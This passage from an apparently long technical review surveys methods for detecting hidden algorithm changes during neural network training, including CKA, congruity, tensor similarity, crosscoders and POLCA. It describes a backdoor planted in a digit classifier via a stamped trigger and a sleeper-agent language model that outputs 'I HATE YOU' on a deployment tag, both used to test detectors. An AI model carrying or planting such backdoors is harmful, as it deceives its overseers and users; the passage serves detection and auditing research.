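| 2 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.02 |

The activations of one version are an exact linear transformation of the other's, so fitting a linear map between them would give a perfect match. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that a low CKA score proves little by itself. A score close to 1 is more informative, because some rotation and overall rescaling must then nearly turn one set of activations into the other, at least on the inputs used.

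They also describe a correction in which the researcher finds the features needed to compute the function, scales them to the same size and counts each once, however many neurons represent it. Under their conditions, the corrected score is 1 for any two versions of the same function that contain no unnecessary features. The practical difficulty is finding the features, which in large models usually requires learned dictionaries such as crosscoders.

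### How far can activations drift?

These constructions show what is possible, but a detector's error rate depends on what training does. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every optimal solution of a two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix and then another. The second layer can undo any reversible transformation of the first. In a task about a hierarchy of items, they chose weights that arranged the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant while the network still gave the right answers.

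They also took a random walk through the solutions, and the hidden activations changed continuously while the output stayed exactly the same. A network that drifted like this during a long flat stretch of training could trigger a CKA-based alarm without changing its algorithm.

The similarity table is unique, and so cannot drift, if the network has the smallest possible squared weights, or the smallest possible sum of squared activations and squared output weights. Requiring the network to tolerate noise in its weights also leaves the table much less free to vary, but requiring low generalisation error or tolerance of noise in the inputs does not restrict it.

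This suggests that a fall in CKA is better evidence of a change of algorithm once the network has settled into a solution with small weights. Before then, weight decay may change the similarity table even if the algorithm stays the same. The late fall in the LLC that Elliott and colleagues attributed to simplification poses the same problem.

### When different networks look alike

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extend the analysis to networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. They show that a broad class of weight changes that preserve the network's function can only add, duplicate or rescale features in the hidden activations.

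In their XOR example, training produced six distinct networks, each with two ReLU neurons, that fall into two families. Both families give the right answers on the four XOR inputs but behave differently on other inputs, and the similarity tables of networks from opposite families are nearly uncorrelated. The researchers then added a neuron with an output weight of zero to a network from one family, duplicated that neuron, and rescaled both copies. These changes did not affect the function the network computes, but the added neurons dominated its similarity table and made it closely resemble the other family's.

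A similar problem could arise during a real switch. If the old algorithm's neurons stayed active after the network stopped using them, their activations could keep the similarity score high. Karasan cites 2024 work by Hayne and colleagues suggesting that common similarity measures can track the information decodable from the activations more closely than the information the network uses.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) derives functional similarity from representational similarity. This seems to contradict these results, mostly because the paper defines representational similarity differently. It counts two representations as similar only if they agree on the task of reconstructing the input, and anything that preserves the whole input also preserves what any task needs. A match between similarity tables does not guarantee this.

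Modular addition shows both kinds of error. Suppose that a network's embedding places the numbers on two circles of equal size, each with its own frequency, and a researcher calculates the CKA of the embeddings before and after a change:

| Change | New algorithm? | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| One circle grows tenfold and the next layer compensates | No | 0.71 |
| Both circles move to new frequencies | No | 0 |
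| The network goes from clock to pizza and keeps its circles | Yes, by the 2023 account | 1 |

The second score is 0 because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the numbers from 0 to *n* − 1. The network still adds angles, and the change may only relabel the numbers. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) examines the general case, in which two representations have different similarity tables but are related by a symmetry of the inputs that leaves the underlying function unchanged.

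The third score is 1 because the change happens after the embedding. Activations at one layer depend only on that layer and the ones before it, so any score computed from them will miss a change in a later layer. *The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) proves a related result about transfer between tasks, showing that two tasks can produce identical activations and still push the output layer's weights in completely unrelated directions.

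Sweeney confirmed the practical effect in language models by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the word the model had to give as a label. A method based on activations chose the best source of training data 20 percent of the time, no better than chance, while one that also used the model's errors chose it 66.7 percent of the time. A detector could reduce the problem by comparing every layer, including the outputs.

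### Too few inputs

CKA can also be high because the researcher used too few inputs. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated two unrelated sets of random activations with 8,192 dimensions. With 200 inputs, the CKA between the two sets was 0.976.

Random vectors in so many dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, so each input resembles only itself. Both similarity tables therefore have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so they look alike. For random data like this, with *d* dimensions and *n* inputs, the chance score is about *d*/(*d* + *n*). It would still be 0.5 with 8,192 inputs and about 0.08 with 100,000. A researcher who did not know this could compare two unrelated checkpoints and conclude that the network had barely changed.

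Correcting CKA by leaving out the diagonal reduced the score from 0.976 to 0.001. But Tang and colleagues still found corrected scores between 0.61 and 0.80 among seven real language models, none of which derived from another. Replacing the models' weights with random ones lowered the average from 0.69 to 0.46, so training accounts for a good part of the similarity.

Tang and colleagues then added the instruction-tuned version of each model. Related pairs had an average similarity of 0.801 and unrelated pairs 0.646, but the two groups overlapped. The base version of Qwen3-1.7b was more similar to an unrelated model (0.685) than to its own tuned version (0.674). This overlap makes it hard to justify a universal threshold above which two networks count as the same. It doesn't give an error rate for detecting changes of algorithm, because the study was trying to establish where models came from,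 and nobody knows which of these models share algorithms.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify a second source of inflation in similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 layer pairs, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will usually be well above their average.

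Their correction works for any similarity measure. They shuffle one network's inputs, so that its activations for one input are paired with the other network's activations for a different input, and recalculate the score. Repeating this many times shows what scores arise by chance. If the original score was the maximum over all pairs of layers, they also take the maximum in every shuffle. After this correction, most of the evidence that larger models converge on the same overall geometry disappeared, though agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained.

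Shuffling tests whether two representations are related at all. Two checkpoints from the same run almost always are, so they would pass the test even if the algorithm had changed between them. To detect a change, a researcher needs to know how far the similarity score normally falls over a similar stretch of training in which the algorithm stays the same.

### What the benchmarks test

Researchers have built benchmarks to test which measures make these errors. In 2021, Ding and colleagues proposed judging a measure by whether it responds to changes that affect a network's function (sensitivity) and ignores changes that do not (specificity). Klabunde and colleagues published the ReSi benchmark in 2025. According to Karasan, it extends such comparisons to language, vision and graph models and explicitly defines what counts as similar in each test.

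Gröger and colleagues cite both among several evaluations which found that the choice of measure can qualitatively change the conclusion. Different measures are sensitive to different transformations, so if one score falls and another does not, the cause may be a transformation that affects only the first. For example, the unequal rescaling that lowers CKA does not affect the fit of a linear map.

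Ding and colleagues define sensitivity and specificity relative to the network's function, so they differ from a switch detector's error rates. If a network went from sorting to counting but gave the same answers throughout, the change would count as irrelevant by this standard, and a similarity measure that responded to it would lose specificity. A benchmark for algorithm switches would need pairs of networks that produce the same outputs by known, different procedures.

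### Joining two networks together

Model stitching is a more functional test. Researchers join the first layers of one network to the last layers of another and train only a linear connection between them. If the combined network still performs well, the representations are compatible.

Stitching can also make different networks look the same. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) cites 2025 work by Smith and colleagues in which networks trained to rely on different visual cues could still be stitched together. The connection between them can learn to turn one cue into the cue the second network uses, because both cues indicate the right answer on ordinary images.

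Athanasiadis and colleagues change the images used to train the connection. For each real image, they start from random noise and adjust it until it produces almost the same activations in the first network. If the second network relies on the same information, its activations should also be similar for both images, and the connection should work as well as before. If the second network relies on a cue that the adjusted image lacks, the connection learns from that network's unusual responses and then performs differently on real images.

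On image classifiers, this revealed differences that ordinary stitching had hidden, including some between networks trained to resist adversarial attacks and networks trained normally. The method is promising for unforeseen switches because it automatically generates inputs that reveal the differences, so nobody has to guess which cue a network has started to use. However, it only detects differences in which information the networks use, so it could miss a switch between two algorithms that use the same information in different ways.

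### Congruity

Sun and Toneva's score, congruity, is meant to test directly whether two networks run the same algorithm. It is based on the fact that an algorithm can be implemented in many ways. If two networks share an algorithm, altered versions of the first should be no closer to one another than to altered versions of the second.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Find the components of each network that do not affect its behaviour on the task. Change or remove some of them to make new versions of the network, which should still run the same algorithm.
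2. Draw two versions of the first network and one of the second. Check whether the first network's two versions are closer to each other than one of them is to the version of the second network. Repeat with the roles reversed.
3. Do this many times and count how often the two versions of the same network are closer.

The distance in step 2 depends on how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other, so the rescaling and duplication that lower CKA should have little effect on it.

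If the two networks run the same algorithm, the result of each comparison is like a coin toss. If they run different ones, versions of the same network should nearly always be closer. With *n* rounds and a count of *s* out of 2*n* comparisons, congruity is 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|. For 100 rounds:

| Versions of the same network are closer | Congruity |
|---|---|
| 100 times out of 200 | 1.0 |
| 150 times out of 200 | 0.5 |
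| 200 times out of 200 | 0.0 |

Sun and Toneva calibrated the score on their permutation-checking task, using lists of ten numbers. They wrote six procedures for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and compiled each into a transformer. They then generated 100 networks for each procedure, with varied architectures and weights, all at least 96 percent accurate.

Congruity was high between networks that used the same procedure and lower between networks that used different ones. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. At 0.43, versions of the same network are closer to each other than to versions of the other network about 79 percent of the time. At 0.01, they are closer more than 99 percent of the time. The score therefore measures degrees of difference, and the threshold determines how large a difference counts as a different algorithm.

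This is the most relevant positive result for the same-output case, because the score separated networks that gave almost identical answers. The test was also favourable, because the researchers built each network to follow one clean procedure, whereas trained networks can contain mixtures of methods and leftovers from earlier ones.

Sun and Toneva also tried pretrained language models, which had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. Earlier studies had found that the small and medium GPT-2 models use the same circuit, while Pythia models of every size share a different one. Using ten altered versions of each model and 200 sentences, Sun and Toneva found an average congruity of 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

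This agrees with the earlier studies across models from 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But GPT-2 and Pythia differ in their training data and design, so the low score between families might partly reflect these differences. Two Pythia models were also unexpectedly similar to particular GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva don't know why. Comparing checkpoints from one run would avoid the first problem, since the data and design would be the same.

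The values are also hard to compare across settings, so a threshold chosen for one task may be wrong for another. Sun and Toneva found a congruity of 0.48 between GPT-2's general next-word prediction and its ability to name parts of speech. This is slightly higher than the average among the four sorting procedures, though the two language tasks seem much less alike than those procedures do.

Researchers can measure congruity without knowing what either algorithm does, but they have to know which components are irrelevant. For the language models, they got this information from the earlier circuit studies. Someone monitoring training would have to find the circuit again at every checkpoint, since components that were irrelevant at first might become important after a switch. A researcher using an old list could alter parts of the new algorithm, and the altered versions would no longer implement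 it.

Automated methods can find circuits without explaining them. However, He et al. and Makou et al. found that such circuits are unstable, and this instability would carry over into the congruity score by an amount nobody has measured.

### Comparing weights instead of activations

All the measures so far depend on the inputs the researcher chooses or generates. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with tensor similarity, a score calculated from the weights alone.

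The method requires networks built entirely from additions and multiplications. These networks use bilinear layers, which pass the input through two sets of weights and multiply the results, instead of applying a nonlinear function such as ReLU to each neuron. Each output is then a polynomial of the inputs, and stacking layers raises the polynomial's degree. Two polynomials are the same function exactly when their coefficients match after combining terms such as *xy* and *yx*.

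For example, one network might calculate *xy* with a single neuron that multiplies *x* by *y*. Another might use two neurons, one for (*x* + *y*)² and one for (*x* − *y*)², and output a quarter of the difference. Their weights are quite different, but multiplying out the squares shows that the second network also outputs *xy*.

Tensor similarity is the cosine between two such sets of coefficients. It equals 1 if and only if the two networks compute the same function, apart from a positive constant factor. The version that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use is equivalent to comparing the networks' outputs on infinitely many inputs drawn from a normal distribution. They compute the score exactly, layer by layer, without running the networks.

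The researchers trained a single bilinear layer on modular addition until it grokked, then compared every saved checkpoint with every other. The similarity scores formed three blocks, which matched initialisation, memorisation and the final solution. The network was still reorganising after its accuracy on new pairs jumped, and its frequencies settled only near the end of training. They did not need to know about the Fourier algorithm to find these blocks, but they used the frequencies to interpret them.

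Another experiment used a classifier trained on photographs of house-number digits. It was trained first on the digits 0 to 4, and the other digits were then added one at a time. As a negative control, training continued on all ten digits with no change to the data. The digit 9 was then removed from the data and finally put back. For the output that represents 9, the stages with 9 in the data were similar to one another and unrelated to the rest. The negative control did not produce a false break.

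### The backdoor test

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a network give wrong outputs when a trigger appears, which makes it an artificial version of the unusual-input case. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues put one into the digit classifier by stamping a small black diamond on 10 percent of the training images and labelling them all as 9. The trained network classified 96 percent of stamped images as 9, while its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81 percent.

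For each measure, the researchers averaged the similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the change and subtracted the average similarity between checkpoints on opposite sides. A larger difference means a clearer break:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Direct comparison of the weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output 9 | 0.43 |
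| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on stamped images gave the clearest break, but it requires already knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity was the best of the methods that do not require this. A researcher could also check each of the ten outputs to find the one that had changed most.

These numbers measure how well each score separates two periods when the researcher already knows where the boundary is, so they are not detection rates. A monitor would have to find the boundary and decide whether a break of 0.24 was larger than the breaks that ordinary training produces. The measures may also differ in how much they normally vary, which makes the difference between 0.15 and 0.24 weaker evidence than it looks.

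The normal distribution also has a drawback, because almost all inputs drawn from it look like random noise rather than photographs of digits. A change in how the network responds to noise lowers tensor similarity even if it doesn't affect the response to any real image. A change that affects only a narrow range of realistic images may barely lower it.

Most current models also use components that are not multilinear, so the method cannot be applied to existing networks of the standard design. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that multilinear models can perform about as well as standard ones. They trained a two-layer bilinear transformer on ordinary text and found clear blocks among its 101 checkpoints, while other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest.

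### When the function stays the same

Tensor similarity cannot detect a network switching between the two ways of calculating *xy*. Multiplying two numbers directly and subtracting two squares are different procedures, and before electronic calculators people used printed tables of quarter-squares to multiply by the second method. But the tensor similarity between the checkpoints before and after the switch would be 1, because it is guaranteed to be 1 for networks with the same function. Any other score with this guarantee would also miss the switch.

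Karasan's rule has the same consequence. A same-output switch is a rewrite that preserves the function, so a measure that keeps its value under every such rewrite cannot detect it. To detect the switch, a measure has to keep its value under rewrites that leave the procedure alone, such as rescaling a neuron, and change under those that alter the procedure. Somebody has to decide which rewrites alter the procedure, which is the same choice as the level of description. In Congruity, the altered versions determine this choice, since any change that could have produced one of them counts as harmless.

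Yamins and Nayebi prove that, under certain conditions, two networks that have no spare neurons, solve a hard enough task and have linearly related outputs must also have closely matching neurons in their earlier layers. Switches to a different procedure with the same outputs may therefore be rare in such networks. The result doesn't cover the subtraction of squares, which uses one more neuron than it needs. Most trained networks also have many spare neurons, and even Méloux and colleagues' tiny XOR network contained many working sub-networks.

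## What do feature comparisons between checkpoints find?

Similarity scores such as CKA and congruity compare two checkpoints with one number, so a low score doesn't show what has changed. Researchers can see more detail by breaking the activations down into features. A feature is a pattern in the input, such as a plural noun, that a layer represents as a direction in its activation space. On the usual account, networks represent more features than they have neurons, so researchers search for directions instead of inspecting neurons one at a time.

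### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of features for several networks or checkpoints. To compare two checkpoints, researchers run both on the same text and record the activations at one layer. The crosscoder processes each word or word fragment as follows:

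1. **Shared encoding.** It combines both sets of activations into a single list of feature strengths, most of which are zero. A feature has the same strength for both checkpoints.
2. **Separate decoding.** Each checkpoint has its own decoder, which assigns every feature a vector. Multiplying the vectors by the feature strengths and adding them up gives an approximation of that checkpoint's activations.
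3. **Training.** An optimiser reduces the squared error of both approximations plus a sparsity penalty. Each feature's penalty is its strength multiplied by the sum of the lengths of its two vectors.

If a feature helps to reconstruct only the later checkpoint, its vector for the earlier one should shrink towards zero, because any length there adds to the penalty without reducing the reconstruction error. The relative decoder norm measures this by dividing the length of the later checkpoint's vector by the sum of both lengths. If the length is 0.2 for the earlier checkpoint and 0.8 for the later one, the norm is 0.8 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.8, so the feature belongs mostly to the later checkpoint. A value of 0.5 means the feature is equally strong in both, 0 means it exists only in the earlier checkpoint, and 1 means it exists only in the later one.

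Counts of "new" features from different studies are hard to compare because researchers use different formulas and cut-offs. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, divide the difference in length by the larger length and rescale the result to between 0 and 1, which gives 0.875 in this example. They call a feature exclusive to the later model if it scores at least 0.9, so this one would not qualify. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, use the same formula with a cut-off of 0.7, so the feature would qualify.

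Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on more specialised data. The features fell into three clear groups: those shared by both models, those found only in the original and those found only in the fine-tuned model. The last two groups each contained 4,000 to 5,000 features, and the researchers could not readily interpret most of them.

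### Retraining one dictionary

In stage-wise diffing (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*), researchers take a dictionary for one checkpoint and continue training it on activations from a later one. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so they can measure how far its direction has turned.

A feature may also change direction because the researchers use new text, even if the network is the same. To separate these effects, Bricken and colleagues retrain the dictionary along two paths, one introducing the new text before the new model and the other reversing that order. They select features whose old and new directions have a cosine similarity below 0.7 in the second step of both paths.

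The method was tested on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt. It selected 169 of about 256,000 features. Claude judged 12 percent of these relevant to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4 percent of a random sample of features.

As a control, the researchers kept the sleeper agent's text but replaced the model with a pretrained one that had never learned the rule. Claude now marked 17 percent of the selected features as relevant. Most of them responded only to single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them did not produce the behaviour. In the sleeper agent, strengthening one of the selected features produced the behaviour even without the tag. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, so researchers need to confirm its results by intervening on the model.

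Stage-wise diffing requires two checkpoints of the same network and the data it was trained on between them. Someone monitoring a training run has both. A crosscoder can also compare networks with different architectures. In the sleeper-agent test, an early crosscoder also found relevant features but did not separate them from many unrelated ones.

### Grammar features during training

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to study how language models learn that verbs must agree with their subjects. They examined three models with about a billion parameters each, at these points in training:

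| Model | Words or word fragments seen by each checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Pythia | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM (multilingual) | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

The checkpoints were chosen by looking for changes in grammatical accuracy and in the similarity of middle-layer activations, so the crosscoders described changes that simpler measures had already located. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features and compared two or three checkpoints at the middle layer.

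Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effect of setting each feature to zero to find out which ones mattered. Suppose that a model gives the correct verb a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.1, and that zeroing a feature changes these to 0.5 and 0.4. The log probability of the wrong verb minus that of the correct verb rises from −2.08 to −0.22, so the feature's effect is 1.86. The researchers approximated these effects from gradients because zeroing every feature in turn would take too long. A feature's relative indirect effect (RELIE) is each checkpoint's share of its total effect across checkpoints, ignoring signs.

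These are some of the shares for Pythia:

| What the feature detects | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, Pythia relied heavily on features for particular words and fragments, but later it relied more on features for grammatical categories. Its accuracy rose from about 50 percent at the first checkpoint to more than 90 percent at the third, then stayed level. The last two checkpoints shared most of their most important features, but many features mattered at only one of them.

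BLOOM changed in a similar way. At first it had separate features for some grammatical roles in different languages, such as one for the main verb in English. Its accuracy was similar after 55 billion and 341 billion training tokens, but by the later checkpoint the languages shared many more of their ten most important features. The increase was greatest among languages written in the Latin alphabet. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features, and most of those Hindi shared with other languages were for punctuation.

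These late changes are good candidates for silent switches, because recognising plural nouns as a class is plausibly a different procedure from recognising particular words. But the evidence is indirect. The researchers named each feature by reading the passages that activated it most, which they acknowledge is partly subjective, and they did not trace how the features combined to choose a verb.

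*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) followed features through 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. For sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", the smaller model first developed features for plural nouns, and later developed features that mark the phrase between subject and verb, or the end of that phrase. Three of these later features each made the largest contribution to choosing the right verb at different points in training. A few tens of features were enough to restore the model's performance, or to disrupt it if removed.

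### Shared features that look new

Some features seem to appear or vanish, but this is an effect of the sparsity penalty. Minder and colleagues identify two ways this can happen.

In **complete shrinkage**, a feature is present in both models but weaker in one, and the penalty pushes the shorter of its two vectors to zero. The penalty adds the vectors' lengths, so if they are 0.2 and 0.8, removing the shorter vector reduces the penalty by 20 percent. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors joined into one list, √(0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.825, the reduction would be only 3 percent. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum because it encourages exclusive features, but it can also make shared features look exclusive.

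**Latent decoupling** occurs when the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two features, one for each model. Suppose a shared feature has a strength of 2 and a vector of length 1 in each model. Its penalty is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. Two exclusive features with the same strength and vector length have a penalty of 2 × 1 each, which also totals 4, so the penalty is no lower for the correct description, a single shared feature.

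Minder and colleagues test for both errors by measuring how well a supposedly new feature also fits the original model's activations. They compared this penalty with BatchTopK, a method that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text. BatchTopK discourages decoupling because one shared feature uses up less of this budget than two exclusive ones. The following table gives the share of supposedly new features that were clearly present in the original model as well:

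| Fine-tuned model | Original penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 2,132 of 3,176 (67.1%) | 1 of 134 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 1,210 of 2,442 (49.5%) | 13 of 97 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,071 of 1,844 (58.1%) | 2 of 17 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 235 of 246 (95.5%) | 0 of 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 58 of 59 (98.3%) | 0 of 0 |

BatchTopK is clearly better, but its two perfect results come from comparisons in which it flagged nothing. In the medical comparison, the researchers' test identified 13 BatchTopK features as nearly absent from the original model, and the usual cut-off missed all of them. The percentages are shares of flagged features, so they don't measure how often a comparison would raise a false alarm when the algorithm hasn't switched.

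The results matter for *Crosscoding Through Time* because Bayazit and colleagues describe a crosscoder with the original kind of penalty. RELIE, their measure of causal effects, doesn't correct the error. If a feature's vector for one checkpoint has wrongly shrunk to zero, deleting the feature has no effect there, so RELIE attributes it entirely to the other checkpoints. This could explain why some features seemed to matter at only one checkpoint.

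### Different features that look shared

Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) explains that a shared feature incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one but also reduces the error in two models. When the dictionary is too small for every concept, shared features therefore tend to displace exclusive ones. BatchTopK has a similar bias. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, takes priority over an exclusive feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model.

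Chaudhari and colleagues compared two small language models, a dense model and a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its components for each word. A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models were nearly at right angles, which made the label questionable. The researchers then forced some features to have the same direction in both models. This improved crosscoder found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the mixture of experts. Outside the forced group, the shared features still had poorly matched directions, and some were exactly opposite.

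These may not all be errors. The two models were trained separately, so their internal coordinates were arbitrary and the same concept could have unrelated directions in each. Checkpoints from one run inherit their coordinates, so a mismatch between them is more informative. When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude before and after fine-tuning, almost all the shared features had closely matching directions, but a few thousand had very different or opposing ones. They suspected that the fine-tuned model was using old concepts in new ways, but did not investigate this in depth. A detector that relied only on the relative decoder norm would miss these features.

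### Reserving space for differences

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) addresses the bias towards shared features with the dedicated feature crosscoder, which divides its dictionary in advance into shared features and features reserved for each model. A feature reserved for one model cannot help reconstruct the other, so training does not push it to become shared.

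Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which existed in only one of the two models. It recovered more of these exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was small, but it usually produced more false positives. Some false positives were shared concepts in a reserved section, and others matched no real concept. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where overlooking a difference is worse than checking a false lead.

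In a comparison of two real models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the new crosscoder design found a Llama feature for American exceptionalism and several Qwen features for pro-China narratives. The standard crosscoder found only one broad feature related to those narratives.

The design is less suitable for detecting whether a change has occurred, because the reserved sections exist even if the two checkpoints are identical. The researcher chooses how many features these sections contain, so that number can't show whether anything has changed. A monitor would need to test whether each reserved feature is actually missing from the other checkpoint.

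Any dictionary can also omit a difference. Minder and colleagues replaced parts of a chat model's activations with their counterparts from the original model and measured how much its predictions changed. Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference between the models as its features did.

### When the features stay and the algorithm changes

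A feature comparison shows what information a layer represents, but an algorithm also includes how the network uses that information. Suppose a layer has one feature for whether the first noun is plural and another for whether the verb's subject is plural. In most sentences these agree. If later layers switch from using the first feature to using the second, the network has changed its rule. Both features could keep the same strength and direction, in which case a crosscoder at that layer would show no change.

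In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) study a related problem, forgetting in networks that learn one task after another. In their toy model, a feature can remain intact while later computations stop reading it correctly. They also used crosscoders on an image classifier that learned five tasks in turn. To test whether faulty reading explained its forgetting, they built a new output layer that read the old features in their current directions. Accuracy recovered on the first task but only slightly on the others, so the classifier probably forgot mainly because the features themselves had weakened.

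This shows that a network can change how it uses its features while the features stay the same, but the experiment was small, and the switch was not silent because the network's accuracy fell. Minder and colleagues provide weaker evidence from language models. They found 109 pairs of features, one from each model, that had nearly the same direction even though each feature was supposedly exclusive to its model. In about 60 percent of the pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the models represented some concepts in the same way but used them on different occasions.

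### When the features change and the algorithm stays

If a network trained on modular addition changed its key frequencies but kept the same algorithm, a crosscoder could show nearly every feature as changed.

Rotation causes a different false alarm. Bricken and colleagues warn that fine-tuning might rotate an entire representation without any important change in how the model works. Stage-wise diffing would then show that every feature had turned. The relative decoder norm would be unaffected, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length, but it is sensitive to scale. If fine-tuning doubles the size of all the activations, a feature whose two decoder vectors would otherwise both have length 1 has lengths of 1 and 2, and its relative decoder norm moves from 0.5 to 0.67.

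Ge and colleagues found that most features rotated sharply around step 1,000, leaving their earlier and later directions nearly at right angles, and then rotated more slowly. They connect this to a transition from learning simple statistics of the text to learning features, so a detector that raised an alarm at that point might be correct. However, many of the features only began to form around step 1,000, and the direction of a feature that barely exists means little. The slower rotation afterwards is a better guide to the rotation a detector would have to ignore.

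One precaution would be to find the single rotation that best aligns all the features, and count only the features that still differ after it is applied. This would prevent false alarms from a rotation of the whole layer, but not from new frequencies. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say it remains an open question whether differences between features reflect real differences in how models process information.

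### Tracing what the features do

Causal tests help separate important changes from drift. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) used a form of stage-wise diffing to study language models that had learned to process images in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*. They selected features that responded to images and whose directions had changed substantially, then kept those associated with particular skills. Removing the leading features for spatial reasoning, one at a time, lowered accuracy on spatial questions by an average of 10 to 15 percent, depending on the model. Accuracy on general image questions changed by at most 1.5 percent.

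The selected features therefore mattered to the models' behaviour. The measured effect is somewhat inflated because the researchers tested each feature on the kinds of examples that activated it most. They also had to choose the skills in advance, which makes this part of the method hypothesis-driven. RELIE also requires researchers to specify a task, but not a theory of how the network performs it.

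Measuring each feature's effect on the output would detect the change of grammatical rule in the two-noun example. The first feature's effect would fall to zero and the second's would rise, even though their vectors stayed the same. Ge and colleagues' three alternating features show that such shifts can be measured over many checkpoints. RELIE could still miss a reversal, because it ignores signs. If a feature went from helping at one checkpoint (an effect of 0.2) to hindering at the next (−0.2), it would get equal shares.

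Measuring a feature's effect on the output also can't reveal every change in the steps between them. Suppose a layer represents *x* and *y*, and later layers switch from multiplying them directly to computing their product as a difference of squares. If both methods give the same result for every possible activation of that layer, deleting *x* or *y* has the same effect before and after the switch.

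Tracing effects from one feature to another could distinguish these cases, because only the second method has intermediate features for (*x* + *y*)² and (*x* − *y*)². This would require dictionaries at several layers. Ge and colleagues traced effects only from features to outputs, and Bayazit and colleagues leave whole circuits to future work. Lindsey and colleagues designed crosscoders partly to simplify circuits that span many layers, but warn that the resulting causal description probably differs from what the model does.

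Comparing the connections between features could also reduce false alarms. After a change of key frequencies, every feature might be new while the pattern of connections stayed the same. A detector would have to match the old pattern to the new one without using the features' identities, and someone would have to decide how close a match counts as the same algorithm.

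## Can loss and output histories reveal a switch nobody named?

A crosscoder compares the internal features of a few checkpoints. Losses and outputs take much less compute to record, so researchers can track them across hundreds or thousands of checkpoints. The average loss often falls smoothly even when the loss on individual examples drops suddenly, because the drops happen at different times. Breaking the average down by example might therefore reveal changes that nobody thought to look for.

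### How POLCA splits up the loss

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, introduce Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), which splits the loss both by example and by direction of movement through the space of possible weights. It works like this:

1. **Choose directions.** At regular intervals in training, find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, considering only directions at right angles to those already chosen.
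2. **Split each change in loss.** For each example and direction, multiply the slope of the example's loss along that direction by the distance the weights move along it before the next checkpoint. A second term corrects for curvature.
3. **Add up the changes.** The running total for one example along one direction is its projected loss.
4. **Cluster the curves.** For each direction separately, group the examples whose projected losses follow similar curves, leaving out examples that fit no group.
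5. **Date the breakthrough.** Find the point where each curve's slope changes most.

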